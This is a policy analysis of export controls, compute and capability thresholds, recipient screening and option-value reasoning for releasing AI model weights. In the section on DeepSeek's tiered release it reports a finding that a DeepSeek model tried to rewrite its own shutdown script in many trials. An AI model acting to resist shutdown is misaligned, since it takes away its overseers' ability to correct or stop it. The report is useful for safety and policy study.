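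Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss strong models, and that since June 2026 Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. At a sixfold yearly rate of progress, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months. A threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore have matched the original one in spring 2026 and been out of date again by the time Anthropic proposed it.

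Other researchers point to the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold covers more and more models as companies spend more on training. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time.

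A government that wants a training-compute threshold to keep covering the same dangerous ability has to lower it as training becomes more efficient, while one that wants to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise it as companies spend more. Neither change is enough for a restriction on weights. A lower threshold is useful only if high-risk parties cannot already download an equally capable open model, and a count of training operations does not measure whether they can.

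### When an open model catches up

BIS exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open model. It reasoned that no one would have reason to steal such a model when they could download one that was as good or better. A new closed model therefore stays controlled only until open models catch up. If they trail by three months, control lasts about three months.

For example, suppose that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had used enough computation to fall under 4E091, and that the control ended once an open-weight model equalled its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days later, on 4 November, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the two models on a par on that index. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to send Fable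 5.1's weights abroad until 4 November.

Fable 5, released on 9 June, would have stayed under control for longer. It scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the same publication would have ended the control on it after 148 days, unless another open model had done so earlier. One open release can end the control on two generations of closed models, and the newer one may have been controlled for only a few weeks. In practice, the control would have started somewhat earlier than these dates suggest, because companies hold a model's weights for some time before releasing it.

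This arrangement also lets foreign companies affect how long an American control lasts. Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier in early December, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. A Chinese developer that published its weights could therefore have ended the control on an American rival's model months before any American company did. BIS would have had little reason to object, since a high-risk party could by then download the Chinese model.

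The comparison is less reliable when the two models have different strengths. BIS intended to use "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but someone planning a cyberattack cares about one ability. A closed model could lose its protection because an open model matched it on average, even if the closed model was still well ahead in the skill that made it dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has come out since then, so the gap may have narrowed.

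Benchmarks also go out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests to compare models from different periods, because each test reflects the time when it was written. Two models that get nearly everything right on an old test will look equal even when one is much better at harder work. An agency would have to keep replacing its benchmarks, and each replacement could change which models need a licence.

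The wording of 4E091 created a further difficulty. BIS explained the exemption as a comparison of capability, but wrote it into the entry as a comparison of compute. An official first had to estimate how many operations it would take to build a model as capable as the best open one, using the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt. The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose the estimate was 3 × 10²⁶:

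- A developer with secret, more efficient methods spends 2 × 10²⁶ operations and produces a model much better than any open one. The entry exempts it, although BIS's explanation would not.
- A less skilled developer spends 4 × 10²⁶ and produces a model worse than the best open one. The entry controls it, although BIS's explanation would free it.

BIS added that the estimate should not fall as algorithms improved. Exporters could therefore be certain that a model that was no longer controlled would not become controlled again. It also meant that the exemption could raise the effective threshold above 10²⁶, but nothing in the entry could lower it.

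### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability trigger would require a licence for the weights of any model that passed a set test, such as breaking into a protected network without human help. It targets dangerous capabilities directly, so unlike a compute threshold, it would not become obsolete as algorithms improved. It would also exempt a large model that was good at translation but poor at anything harmful.

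The tests would have to reflect what a holder of the weights can do. A holder can remove the safety training, so testing the public version of a model, which refuses dangerous requests, would reveal too little. A holder may also have more computation than the testers allow, as a state with stolen weights and a large data centre would. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on how much computation an AI agent may use in a test changes how difficult a task it can solve. The institute had already suggested in March 2026 that tests with modest limits understate what models can do in cyberattacks.

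Testers are also running short of tasks that are hard enough. The evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Their work concerns AI research rather than weapons, but testing any complex skill becomes expensive when each task takes an expert several days.

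Passing a test shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it with better tools, more time or more computation. Someone may later find a better way to prompt the model, or connect it to software that makes up for its weaknesses. Tests also provide little evidence about the rest of an attack. A group without a laboratory or practical skill might fail to grow a pathogen even if a model correctly answered every question about how to do it.

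Capability tests also come late, because a developer can work out a model's compute before training begins, but testers need a trained model, and by then employees and data centres already have access to the weights. A capability rule would have to restrict transfers during testing, or a company could send the weights abroad before anyone knew the result. Companies that test their own models also have a commercial reason to find that the models fall below the threshold, which is an argument for having a government institute repeat the tests.

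Pretraining loss may be easier to use than compute or a full set of tests, but it is a poor trigger for a licence because two models with the same loss could pose very different risks. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and developers already use it to forecast how strong a model will be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to set common limits on their own progress. But as Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

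Compute thresholds work better when combined with tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to identify models that deserve attention, then evaluations to decide what precautions each one needs. Under 4E091, compute alone was enough to require a licence and, for most destinations, to create a presumption of denial. If reaching 10²⁵ operations led only to testing, a threshold set too low would mean some unnecessary tests, whereas under BIS's design it would have cut off lawful customers in most of the world.

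### Named models and the 0Y521 category

Naming a model avoids all these measurements and lets officials act quickly on a danger they have just learned of, even if it fits no general definition. But a licence requirement for Fable 5 does not cover another company's equally capable model, and it may not cover a retrained version with a new number. Officials would have to keep adding names, and developers could not know in advance whether their next model would be listed.

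The EAR have a temporary category, 0Y521, that lies between a private letter and a permanent entry. The Y stands for the letter that shows the item's type, such as D for software or E for technology. BIS can use the category for an item that no existing entry covers if the item offers a significant military or intelligence advantage or there are foreign policy reasons to control it. The classification lasts a year, and BIS can extend it for two more years if the United States has proposed an international control. In January 2020, BIS used it for a type of software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, and required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada.

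For weights, the category would have two clear advantages over the June 2026 letter. BIS would publish the classification, so every company with a similar model would know that it applied, and the classification would expire after a year unless officials renewed it. BIS would still have to define which models to cover, whether by compute, capability or something else. A year could also be too long. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Fable 5.1 in 64 days, so for about ten months, a one-year control on Fable 5.1's weights would have restricted a model whose overall equal anyone could download. BIS would do better to review the classification whenever a developer published a strong new open model, and to keep it only if the closed model still had a dangerous ability that the open one lacked.

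## Who counts as a high-risk party

A rule on weight transfers also needs to define who may not receive the weights. A hostile state might use a model in its armed forces, and a company under that state's control might have to hand over its copy. A private group might want help with a biological weapon. A recipient with no bad intentions might still lose the weights or pass them to the wrong customer. Officials call all of these parties high-risk, but a check that works for one can be useless for another.

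| Recipient | What to check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile state and its military | Country, and which agency is asking | The agency applies through a civilian institute |
| A company that such a state controls | Owners and the location of the parent company | The state controls the company without owning half of it |
| A private group or individual intending harm | Identity, past conduct and purpose | A first offender has no record, and anyone can invent a purpose |
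| A well-meaning but careless recipient | Security, staff access and onward customers | The paperwork is better than the practice |

A test based only on a party's country would misclassify some parties. A terrorist with a Norwegian passport would pass, as would a Canadian university that left its servers open to the internet, while a cancer hospital in Shanghai would fail.

### Countries and parent companies

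The broadest American test is a list of countries under a US arms embargo, called Country Group D:5, which includes China. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually adds Macau by name, and in its January 2025 control it called the D:5 countries and Macau its countries of concern. Even a British company that qualified for the exception for secure recipients could not have used it to store controlled weights in Beijing.

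A rule based only on the recipient's location is easy to evade. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. It therefore looked at where the recipient and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, are headquartered. Under this test, the Singapore office of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

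BIS now applies the headquarters test to chips but no longer to weights. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. The same rule formally rescinded the January 2025 framework, and Morrison Foerster confirm that this removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights. Only older restrictions on particular parties and purposes still apply to weights.

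Under the November rule, officials also address carelessness country by country. BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A well-run Brazilian data centre therefore needs the same licence as a negligent one. For weights, inspecting the recipient's own security would be a better guide to risk.

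### Named parties and their subsidiaries

The Entity List names foreign organisations and people whose activities the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which exports to that party need a licence, and BIS generally presumes that it will refuse one. Other provisions restrict exports to people under certain financial sanctions and to parties on the Unverified List, whose honesty BIS has been unable to check.

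A list of names is precise, but a listed company can set up a new company that isn't on it. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that, under BIS's long-standing approach, a listing also covered foreign entities that were not "legally distinct" from the listed party, such as its branch offices. The listing did not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS listed that subsidiary too.

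BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025. Under its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, a company automatically falls under the restrictions if one or more listed entities own at least 50 per cent of it. Their stakes are combined, so a company would be covered if one listed firm owned 30 per cent and another owned 25 per cent.

BIS suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China, so the suspension is little evidence that officials thought the test was bad. For now, an unlisted subsidiary can lawfully receive some items that its listed parent cannot, as long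 as it does not pass them on. This is a serious weakness for weights, because the subsidiary could send its parent a copy and still have the original to show an inspector.

Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover a company that a state controls through a 49 per cent stake, the right to appoint its directors, or a law that obliges it to cooperate. A test of actual control would cover these cases, but applying it would be much harder for exporters than adding up shares.

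### Military intelligence and purpose

The rule that Lutnick relied on in June 2026, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, classifies recipients by what they do. It defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. Its examples include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The restriction covers any item subject to the EAR and still applies when these agencies operate abroad.

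Rules for the rest of a country's armed forces are less uniform. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts every item subject to the EAR if it is going to military users in Russia or Belarus, but for China that rule covers only items on a particular list. An ordinary Chinese army unit might therefore receive something that a Chinese military-intelligence unit could not, unless the Entity List or another provision applied.

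Other sections of the EAR prohibit unlicensed exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities. These come closest to a test for a private group planning an attack, but they depend on the intended use of the export, which is a poor way to screen recipients of model weights. A buyer of specialised laboratory equipment has few plausible uses for it, and an exporter can ask whether the order fits the customer's business. Almost any business has a plausible use for a general-purpose model, and a company that obtained one for translation could quickly start using it to find software vulnerabilities.

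### Developers' own rules

Developers can be stricter than the law. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) barred organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of places where the company does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. The news site The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

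Anthropic's test covers many more companies than the suspended BIS rule because it applies to any owner headquartered in an unsupported region, whether or not BIS has listed that owner. However, Anthropic's ownership threshold is slightly higher. A joint venture owned half by a listed Chinese firm and half by a German one meets the BIS threshold but not Anthropic's, although Anthropic could still exclude it under its broader wording about control.

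Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their staff want. It also argues that these companies could use its models to compete with American firms, which is a commercial concern as well as a security one. Anthropic's policy covers hosted services, where a company could be forced to hand over its prompts, the model's answers and anything it had distilled from them. The compulsion argument would be stronger for weights, because the state could demand the whole model.

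### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's licence terms for Llama, its family of open-weight models, prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes how six Chinese researchers nevertheless used a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Meta called any use by the army unauthorised, but had few ways to enforce its terms.

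Other defence researchers also worked with Llama 2. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes a study from the aircraft maker AVIC that used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and a second AI system to make quick tactical adjustments. In simulation, the combination raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at the arms company NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in military training. Cheung calls the licence restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, also describes enforcement as a challenge.

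It is less clear how much the Chinese military gained. ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on measures of translation and summary quality, but both models were small even at the time. ChatBIT's researchers added only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, but Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not specify whether it had entered service. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, so a similar team today would have little need for Llama.

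Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced its support for American national security uses of Llama, although Fortune (2024) noted that the licence ruled out military applications. The ban mattered to American agencies, which had reason to care about Meta's permission, but it did not stop the Chinese researchers. A similar clause would be easier to enforce in a contract to deliver closed weights to a few named customers, because the developer would know who had the weights and could refuse them the next model.

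### What screening can and cannot catch

Suppose that a developer checks every applicant before granting access. The following numbers are illustrative. Of 10,000 applicants, 100 are fronts for a hostile intelligence service. The check catches 90 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest applicants:

- fronts flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- honest applicants flagged: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198
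- total flagged: 90 + 198 = 288
- fronts that get through: 100 − 90 = 10

Only 31 per cent of the flagged applicants are fronts, even though the check is right about most people, because honest applicants outnumber fronts by 99 to 1. If the developer refused everyone flagged, it would turn away more than two honest applicants for every front. If it investigated each of them instead, it would have 288 cases and would still miss the ten fronts that the check failed to flag.

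If screening for hosted access keeps out 90 of 100 fronts for high-risk parties, the other ten get accounts. The provider can still close those accounts, so the damage depends on how many fronts get in and how long they keep access. Keeping out the 90 therefore prevents much of the damage.

Suppose 100 fronts request a model's weights and the developer's check catches 90. Any of the ten that get through can send copies to the 90 the developer refused, so if they all work for the same service, the check has achieved almost nothing. The useful measure is the chance that the check catches every front. If it catches each one independently with probability *p*, the chance of catching all 100 is *p*¹⁰⁰. At 90 per cent that is about 0.003 per cent, and *p* would have to be 99.3 per cent to give the developer an even chance of catching them all. Real fronts are not independent, because a service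 that finds one way past the check will use it again.

Considering fewer applicants reduces the risk far more than modestly improving the check. At the rates above, each applicant has a one in a thousand chance of being a front that gets through (0.01 × 0.10). With 50 applicants instead of 10,000, the chance that no front receives the weights is about 95 per cent (0.999⁵⁰).

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security let exporters send limited quantities of advanced chips to most countries without a licence, because a few chips are not enough to train a frontier model. It made no such allowance for small numbers of copies of controlled weights.

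### Allow-lists and deny-lists

The Entity List is a deny-list, so anyone not on it may receive an item unless another rule applies. An allow-list permits transfers only to approved parties. The difference matters most for unknown parties. A front company registered last week will pass a deny-list, but under an allow-list it has to show who owns it and why it needs the weights.

An allow-list is harder on honest newcomers, who have to wait and produce documents. That would be a heavy burden for a hosted service with millions of users, although Commerce did use an allow-list for Mythos 5 in late June 2026. An allow-list is more reasonable for closed weights, which few organisations need when they can use the model through an API. A short list also gives officials time to inspect each recipient's security, though an approved recipient can still leak the weights.

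BIS listed eighteen partner countries in 2025 for two reasons: their governments had measures against diversion, and their companies would use advanced AI to further interests they shared with the United States. Only the first reason concerns the security of the weights. Poland, a NATO ally, was not on the list, so an application to send controlled weights to a Polish hospital would have faced a presumption of denial. For chips, BIS also let data centre operators in most other countries apply individually for approved status. A similar system for weights could judge the hospital on its own ownership and security.

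### Objections to nationality and country tests

Broad tests can alienate allies. Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, warns that allies who find American policy unpredictable may develop AI outside American influence. He adds that the Entity List often fails to separate dangerous organisations from legitimate ones, and would rather classify models by risk and intended use. BIS has argued that sending weights abroad carries some risk of theft, even when the recipient is trustworthy and its country has strong export controls. That risk justifies imposing security conditions on a British laboratory, but not treating it like a Russian one. Hoefer's alternative also has a weakness, because whoever holds the weights can easily change what they use them for.

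Nationality tests also deprive laboratories of foreign talent, and a researcher's citizenship is weak evidence of their loyalty. A hostile government may put pressure on its citizens abroad, for instance through relatives at home, but a foreign service can also bribe or blackmail an American. These risks are a reason to limit and log everyone's access to the weights. BIS largely accepted this reasoning in January 2025 when it exempted the staff of American and partner-country companies.

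Tests based on foreign status also leave out domestic misuse. Supporters of export controls can fairly answer that these laws target foreign threats and that criminal law covers the rest. But a foreign company can set up an American subsidiary, have a cloud provider in Virginia train a model for it, and receive the weights without any file crossing a border. In 2025, BIS told cloud providers to treat such a customer as a warning sign if its parent was outside the United States and the partner countries. The provider was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. A dishonest customer could say no, so the provider would also have to check who owned the company and who would have access to the weights.

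## Deciding when the danger is uncertain

Officials and developers often have to decide what to do with a model's weights before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. Tests take weeks or months and miss some dangers, and people keep finding new uses for a model long after its release. Publishing dangerous weights is harder to correct than withholding safe ones, because a developer cannot get published weights back. It can publish withheld weights later, although the public will have lost the benefit of having them in the meantime.

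Refusing a transfer can also do some permanent harm. If a hospital goes without a useful model for three months, it cannot go back and use the model for the patients it treated in that time. *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, also warns that restrictions could push investment and talent towards more permissive countries, from which they might not return.

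### Option value

Economists have studied the same problem in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody is sure what it is worth untouched. An owner who waits can still develop the land later, but development destroys the wilderness permanently. They found that if the owner can expect to learn more about the benefits of preservation, waiting is worth more than a comparison of today's expected costs and benefits suggests.

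The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls this extra worth quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. Even someone who does not mind risk and cares only about the average result gains by waiting, because the new information will sometimes prevent a bad decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later examined how the idea relates to work on companies that can postpone an irreversible investment.

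Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive over time regardless of what the owner did with the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". This assumption holds only partly for model weights. A laboratory can test a model for dangerous abilities without publishing it, but some evidence comes only from wide use, such as when outside researchers download a model and find a flaw that its developer missed. If publication were the only way to learn, waiting would yield no information and the argument for delay would fail.

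### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Suppose a new model writes convincing fraudulent emails. Fraud does a great deal of damage, but if criminals can already download several models that write such emails equally well, publishing one more adds very little harm. The benefit of publishing it is also smaller, because honest users can download those other models too.

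In the *Recommendations* section of the same 2024 report, NTIA said it would consider restricting open weights once their marginal risks substantially outweighed their marginal benefits. It concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

Estimates of marginal risk depend on the date of comparison. A model that is far ahead of every open model today may have an open equal in three months, in which case publishing it now adds three months of harm and benefit.

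### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A developer has a model whose weights will be useful for eight quarters, until better models replace it. Once published, the weights yield a benefit of 1 a quarter. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it also causes harm of 12.5 a quarter. If the developer publishes now:

- benefit: 8 × 1 = 8
- expected harm: 0.05 × 12.5 × 8 = 5
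- value: 8 − 5 = 3

The developer could instead wait one quarter for a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones. It would then publish only if the model passed, with seven useful quarters left:

- the model is safe and passes: 0.95 × 0.90 × 7 × 1 = 5.985
- the model is dangerous and passes: 0.05 × 0.20 × 7 × (1 − 12.5) = −0.805
- the test blocks the model: 0
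- value: 5.985 − 0.805 = 5.18

Waiting is therefore worth 2.18 more than publishing now. If the developer waited a quarter and learned nothing, the remaining seven quarters would be worth 2.625, which is 0.375 less than publishing now. The information from the test adds 2.555, which is the quasi-option value.

This result depends on the weights being impossible to recall. If the developer could recall them, it could publish at once, run the test during the first quarter and recall the weights if the model failed. That would be worth 0.375 for the first quarter and 5.18 for the rest, or 5.555 in total, which is better than waiting.

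Now suppose that a rival will publish an equal model after one quarter, whatever the developer does, and that a second such model adds neither benefit nor harm. Publishing now brings the benefits and any harm forward by one quarter, which adds 1 − (0.05 × 12.5) = 0.375. Waiting adds nothing, because the rival's model is already public when the test ends.

### Which assumption decides the result

The table changes one or two inputs at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

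| Change to the example | Publish now | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 5.18 |
| Chance of danger is 1 per cent | 7.00 | 6.08 |
| Chance of danger is 10 per cent | −2.00 | 4.06 |
| Harm is 2.5 a quarter | 7.00 | 5.88 |
| Chance of danger is 0.1 per cent, harm is 1,000 a quarter | 0.00 | 4.90 |
| Test catches only 25 per cent of dangerous models | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Test takes four quarters | 3.00 | 2.96 |
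| Rival publishes after one quarter | 0.375 | 0 |
| Rival publishes after two quarters | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Rival publishes after four quarters | 1.50 | 2.22 |

Waiting for the test result would be slightly better than deciding now even if the test caught only 30 per cent of dangerous models. The test could also take nine months and still be worth the delay.

The chance of danger matters more, and people know least about it. Publishing now is better if that chance is below about 2.2 per cent. Two reasonable officials who put it at 1 and 5 per cent would therefore make opposite decisions, even if they agreed about everything else. Before testing, there may be no way to tell which is right. A very small chance is not a reason to publish if the harm would be large enough, as the row with harm of 1,000 shows.

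The rival's timing alone can reverse the decision. Publishing at once and waiting are about equal if the rival is six months behind, and waiting is better if it is further behind. A developer with these numbers would publish at once given the three-month overall lag that Raschka measured in December 2026, but the choice would be close to even given the six- to seven-month lag that Epoch AI found for cyber skills.

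A developer also has to be fairly sure that the rival will publish. If the rival might never do so, publishing now is better only when the rival has more than about an 85 per cent chance of publishing after one quarter. If the model has more than an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, publishing it a quarter early does more harm than good on average, even when the rival's model is certain to follow.

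The belief that someone else will release a model anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers with equal models each expect the other to publish, both will publish now, and the world will get an outcome worth 3 instead of the 5.18 it would have got if both had waited for the test.

### Restrict until shown safe

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues argued that developers should openly release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. They acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they did not take this as evidence of safety, because capabilities were advancing quickly and the first clear sign of danger might be an attack using a model that was already public. They also pointed out that one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

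The worked example supports this position if the test is reasonably accurate. But no developer can prove a general-purpose model safe against every use, so a strict enough standard becomes a ban. Suppose cautious officials adopt a test that catches 95 per cent of dangerous models but also blocks 60 per cent of safe ones. Waiting for this test would be worth about 2.46, less than publishing the model untested.

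A ban on open release would also limit the evidence-gathering needed to judge the risks, as NTIA argued in 2024. This is a good reason to publish models of modest ability, because what outside researchers learn from them can inform decisions about stronger ones, but it is a weaker reason to publish a model that might be dangerous, since the findings would come too late to inform the decision to release it. A developer can give selected researchers access to such a model without publishing it, although fewer people will then examine it.

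### Monitor and act on evidence

NTIA considered three policies in 2024: restricting open weights, monitoring them while keeping the power to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring. The government would collect evidence about models, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act when a model or a wider trend crossed one. Possible responses ranged from keeping weights off public websites to banning all access to a model, including through an API.

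NTIA recognised that restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model, because afterwards nobody may be able to remove it. It therefore proposed watching closed models for early warning. It called the time between an ability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one the "policymaking runway". If a closed model could suddenly plan a serious cyberattack, officials would have that long to decide what to do about open models.

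The plan relied on open models trailing closed ones by long enough for the government to act. In 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at roughly 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues, and by late 2026 it was about three months on overall scores. In that time an agency would have to notice the new ability, test it, agree on a response and put it into effect. NTIA itself reported that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

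NTIA also recommended considering measures that don't target the weights. If a model helps people make dangerous physical objects, for instance, the government could restrict the materials. Such measures can change the decision about release. In the worked example, it becomes better to publish now if they cut the harm of a dangerous model from 12.5 a quarter to below about 5.9.

### Tiered release by tested risk

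Under a tiered system, the riskier a model proves in testing, the more conditions its developer must meet before publishing the weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted such a system on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the company will judge each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Hosted access and publication of the weights need separate approvals.

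- **L1:** a model weaker than the strongest open model in a given area can go out under standard procedures.
- **L2:** a model that equals or beats the strongest open model, but not the leading closed ones, needs protective measures, tests without external safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- **L3:** DeepSeek may publish a model that matches the leading closed ones only if its analysis shows a documented margin of safety below critical danger levels.

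External safeguards, such as the filters on DeepSeek's servers, can greatly change how a model behaves. In November, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without those filters and in 12 per cent with them.

Comparing a new model with existing open models is a practical way to assess marginal risk, but it allows risk to build up gradually. If each new open model adds 5 per cent to the harm possible with the last, each release looks minor, yet the possible harm doubles after fifteen releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Each release also raises the baseline for the next, so a model that would have been classed as L2 in January might be L1 in June without being any safer.

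DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the company's risk estimates will include a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, along with how uncertain the estimate is and why. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the strongest models. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether DeepSeek ever held back a release because of the cumulative figure.

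A developer can combine tiers with staged release, offering a model first through its own servers and publishing the weights only after a period without serious trouble. In the same illustration, suppose that hosted access in the first quarter gives 60 per cent of the benefit of open weights and 20 per cent of the harm. That quarter is worth 0.6 − (0.05 × 2.5) = 0.475. If the developer runs the test during that quarter and then publishes only a model that passes, the total is 5.655, against 5.18 if it keeps the model back entirely during the test. The gain goes mostly to people who can use a hosted service. A defence contractor that needs the model on its own machines still has to wait.

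Little misuse during the first stage is only limited evidence that releasing the weights would be safe, though, because hosted users work under filters and monitoring. The developer has to test separately what someone could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before everyone else gets the model.

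The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates after a classified assessment of their cyber abilities. A model that was unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen, but ordinary at cyberattacks, would not qualify.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, reports that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days for review, about the length of the test in the worked example. A 30-day test of the same quality would raise the value of waiting from 5.18 to about 5.67, but a shorter test will probably miss more dangerous models. In the example, the 30-day review is at least as good as the 90-day one if it catches at least 69 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 80 per cent for the 90-day review.

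The comparison assumes that a model that fails the test stays closed, but the order gives officials no power to keep it closed. Its section on the framework states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing for the release or publication of models. However, the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later Commerce used one of them against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5 before releasing it, according to HSF Kramer. The bypass that worried officials became known after the release, so the preview did not settle how dangerous the model was, and Anthropic received a sudden order even though it had cooperated.

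### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan was to begin with 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

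OpenAI agreed but said the arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people defending computer systems. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said on 7 July that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decided the timing and scope of their releases. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

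Option value is a weaker reason for this delay than for delaying the publication of weights, because OpenAI was offering hosted access, which it could have withdrawn. A better reason is that much of the harm from a model with strong cyber skills could come in the first weeks, while attackers search for flaws that nobody has fixed. Giving defenders a head start reduces that harm, although only about 20 partners got one, so most defenders had to wait.

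### Judging each model separately

The handling of GPT-5.6 shows that officials judging case by case can assess a particular model's abilities, its safeguards and the state of its rivals within two weeks.

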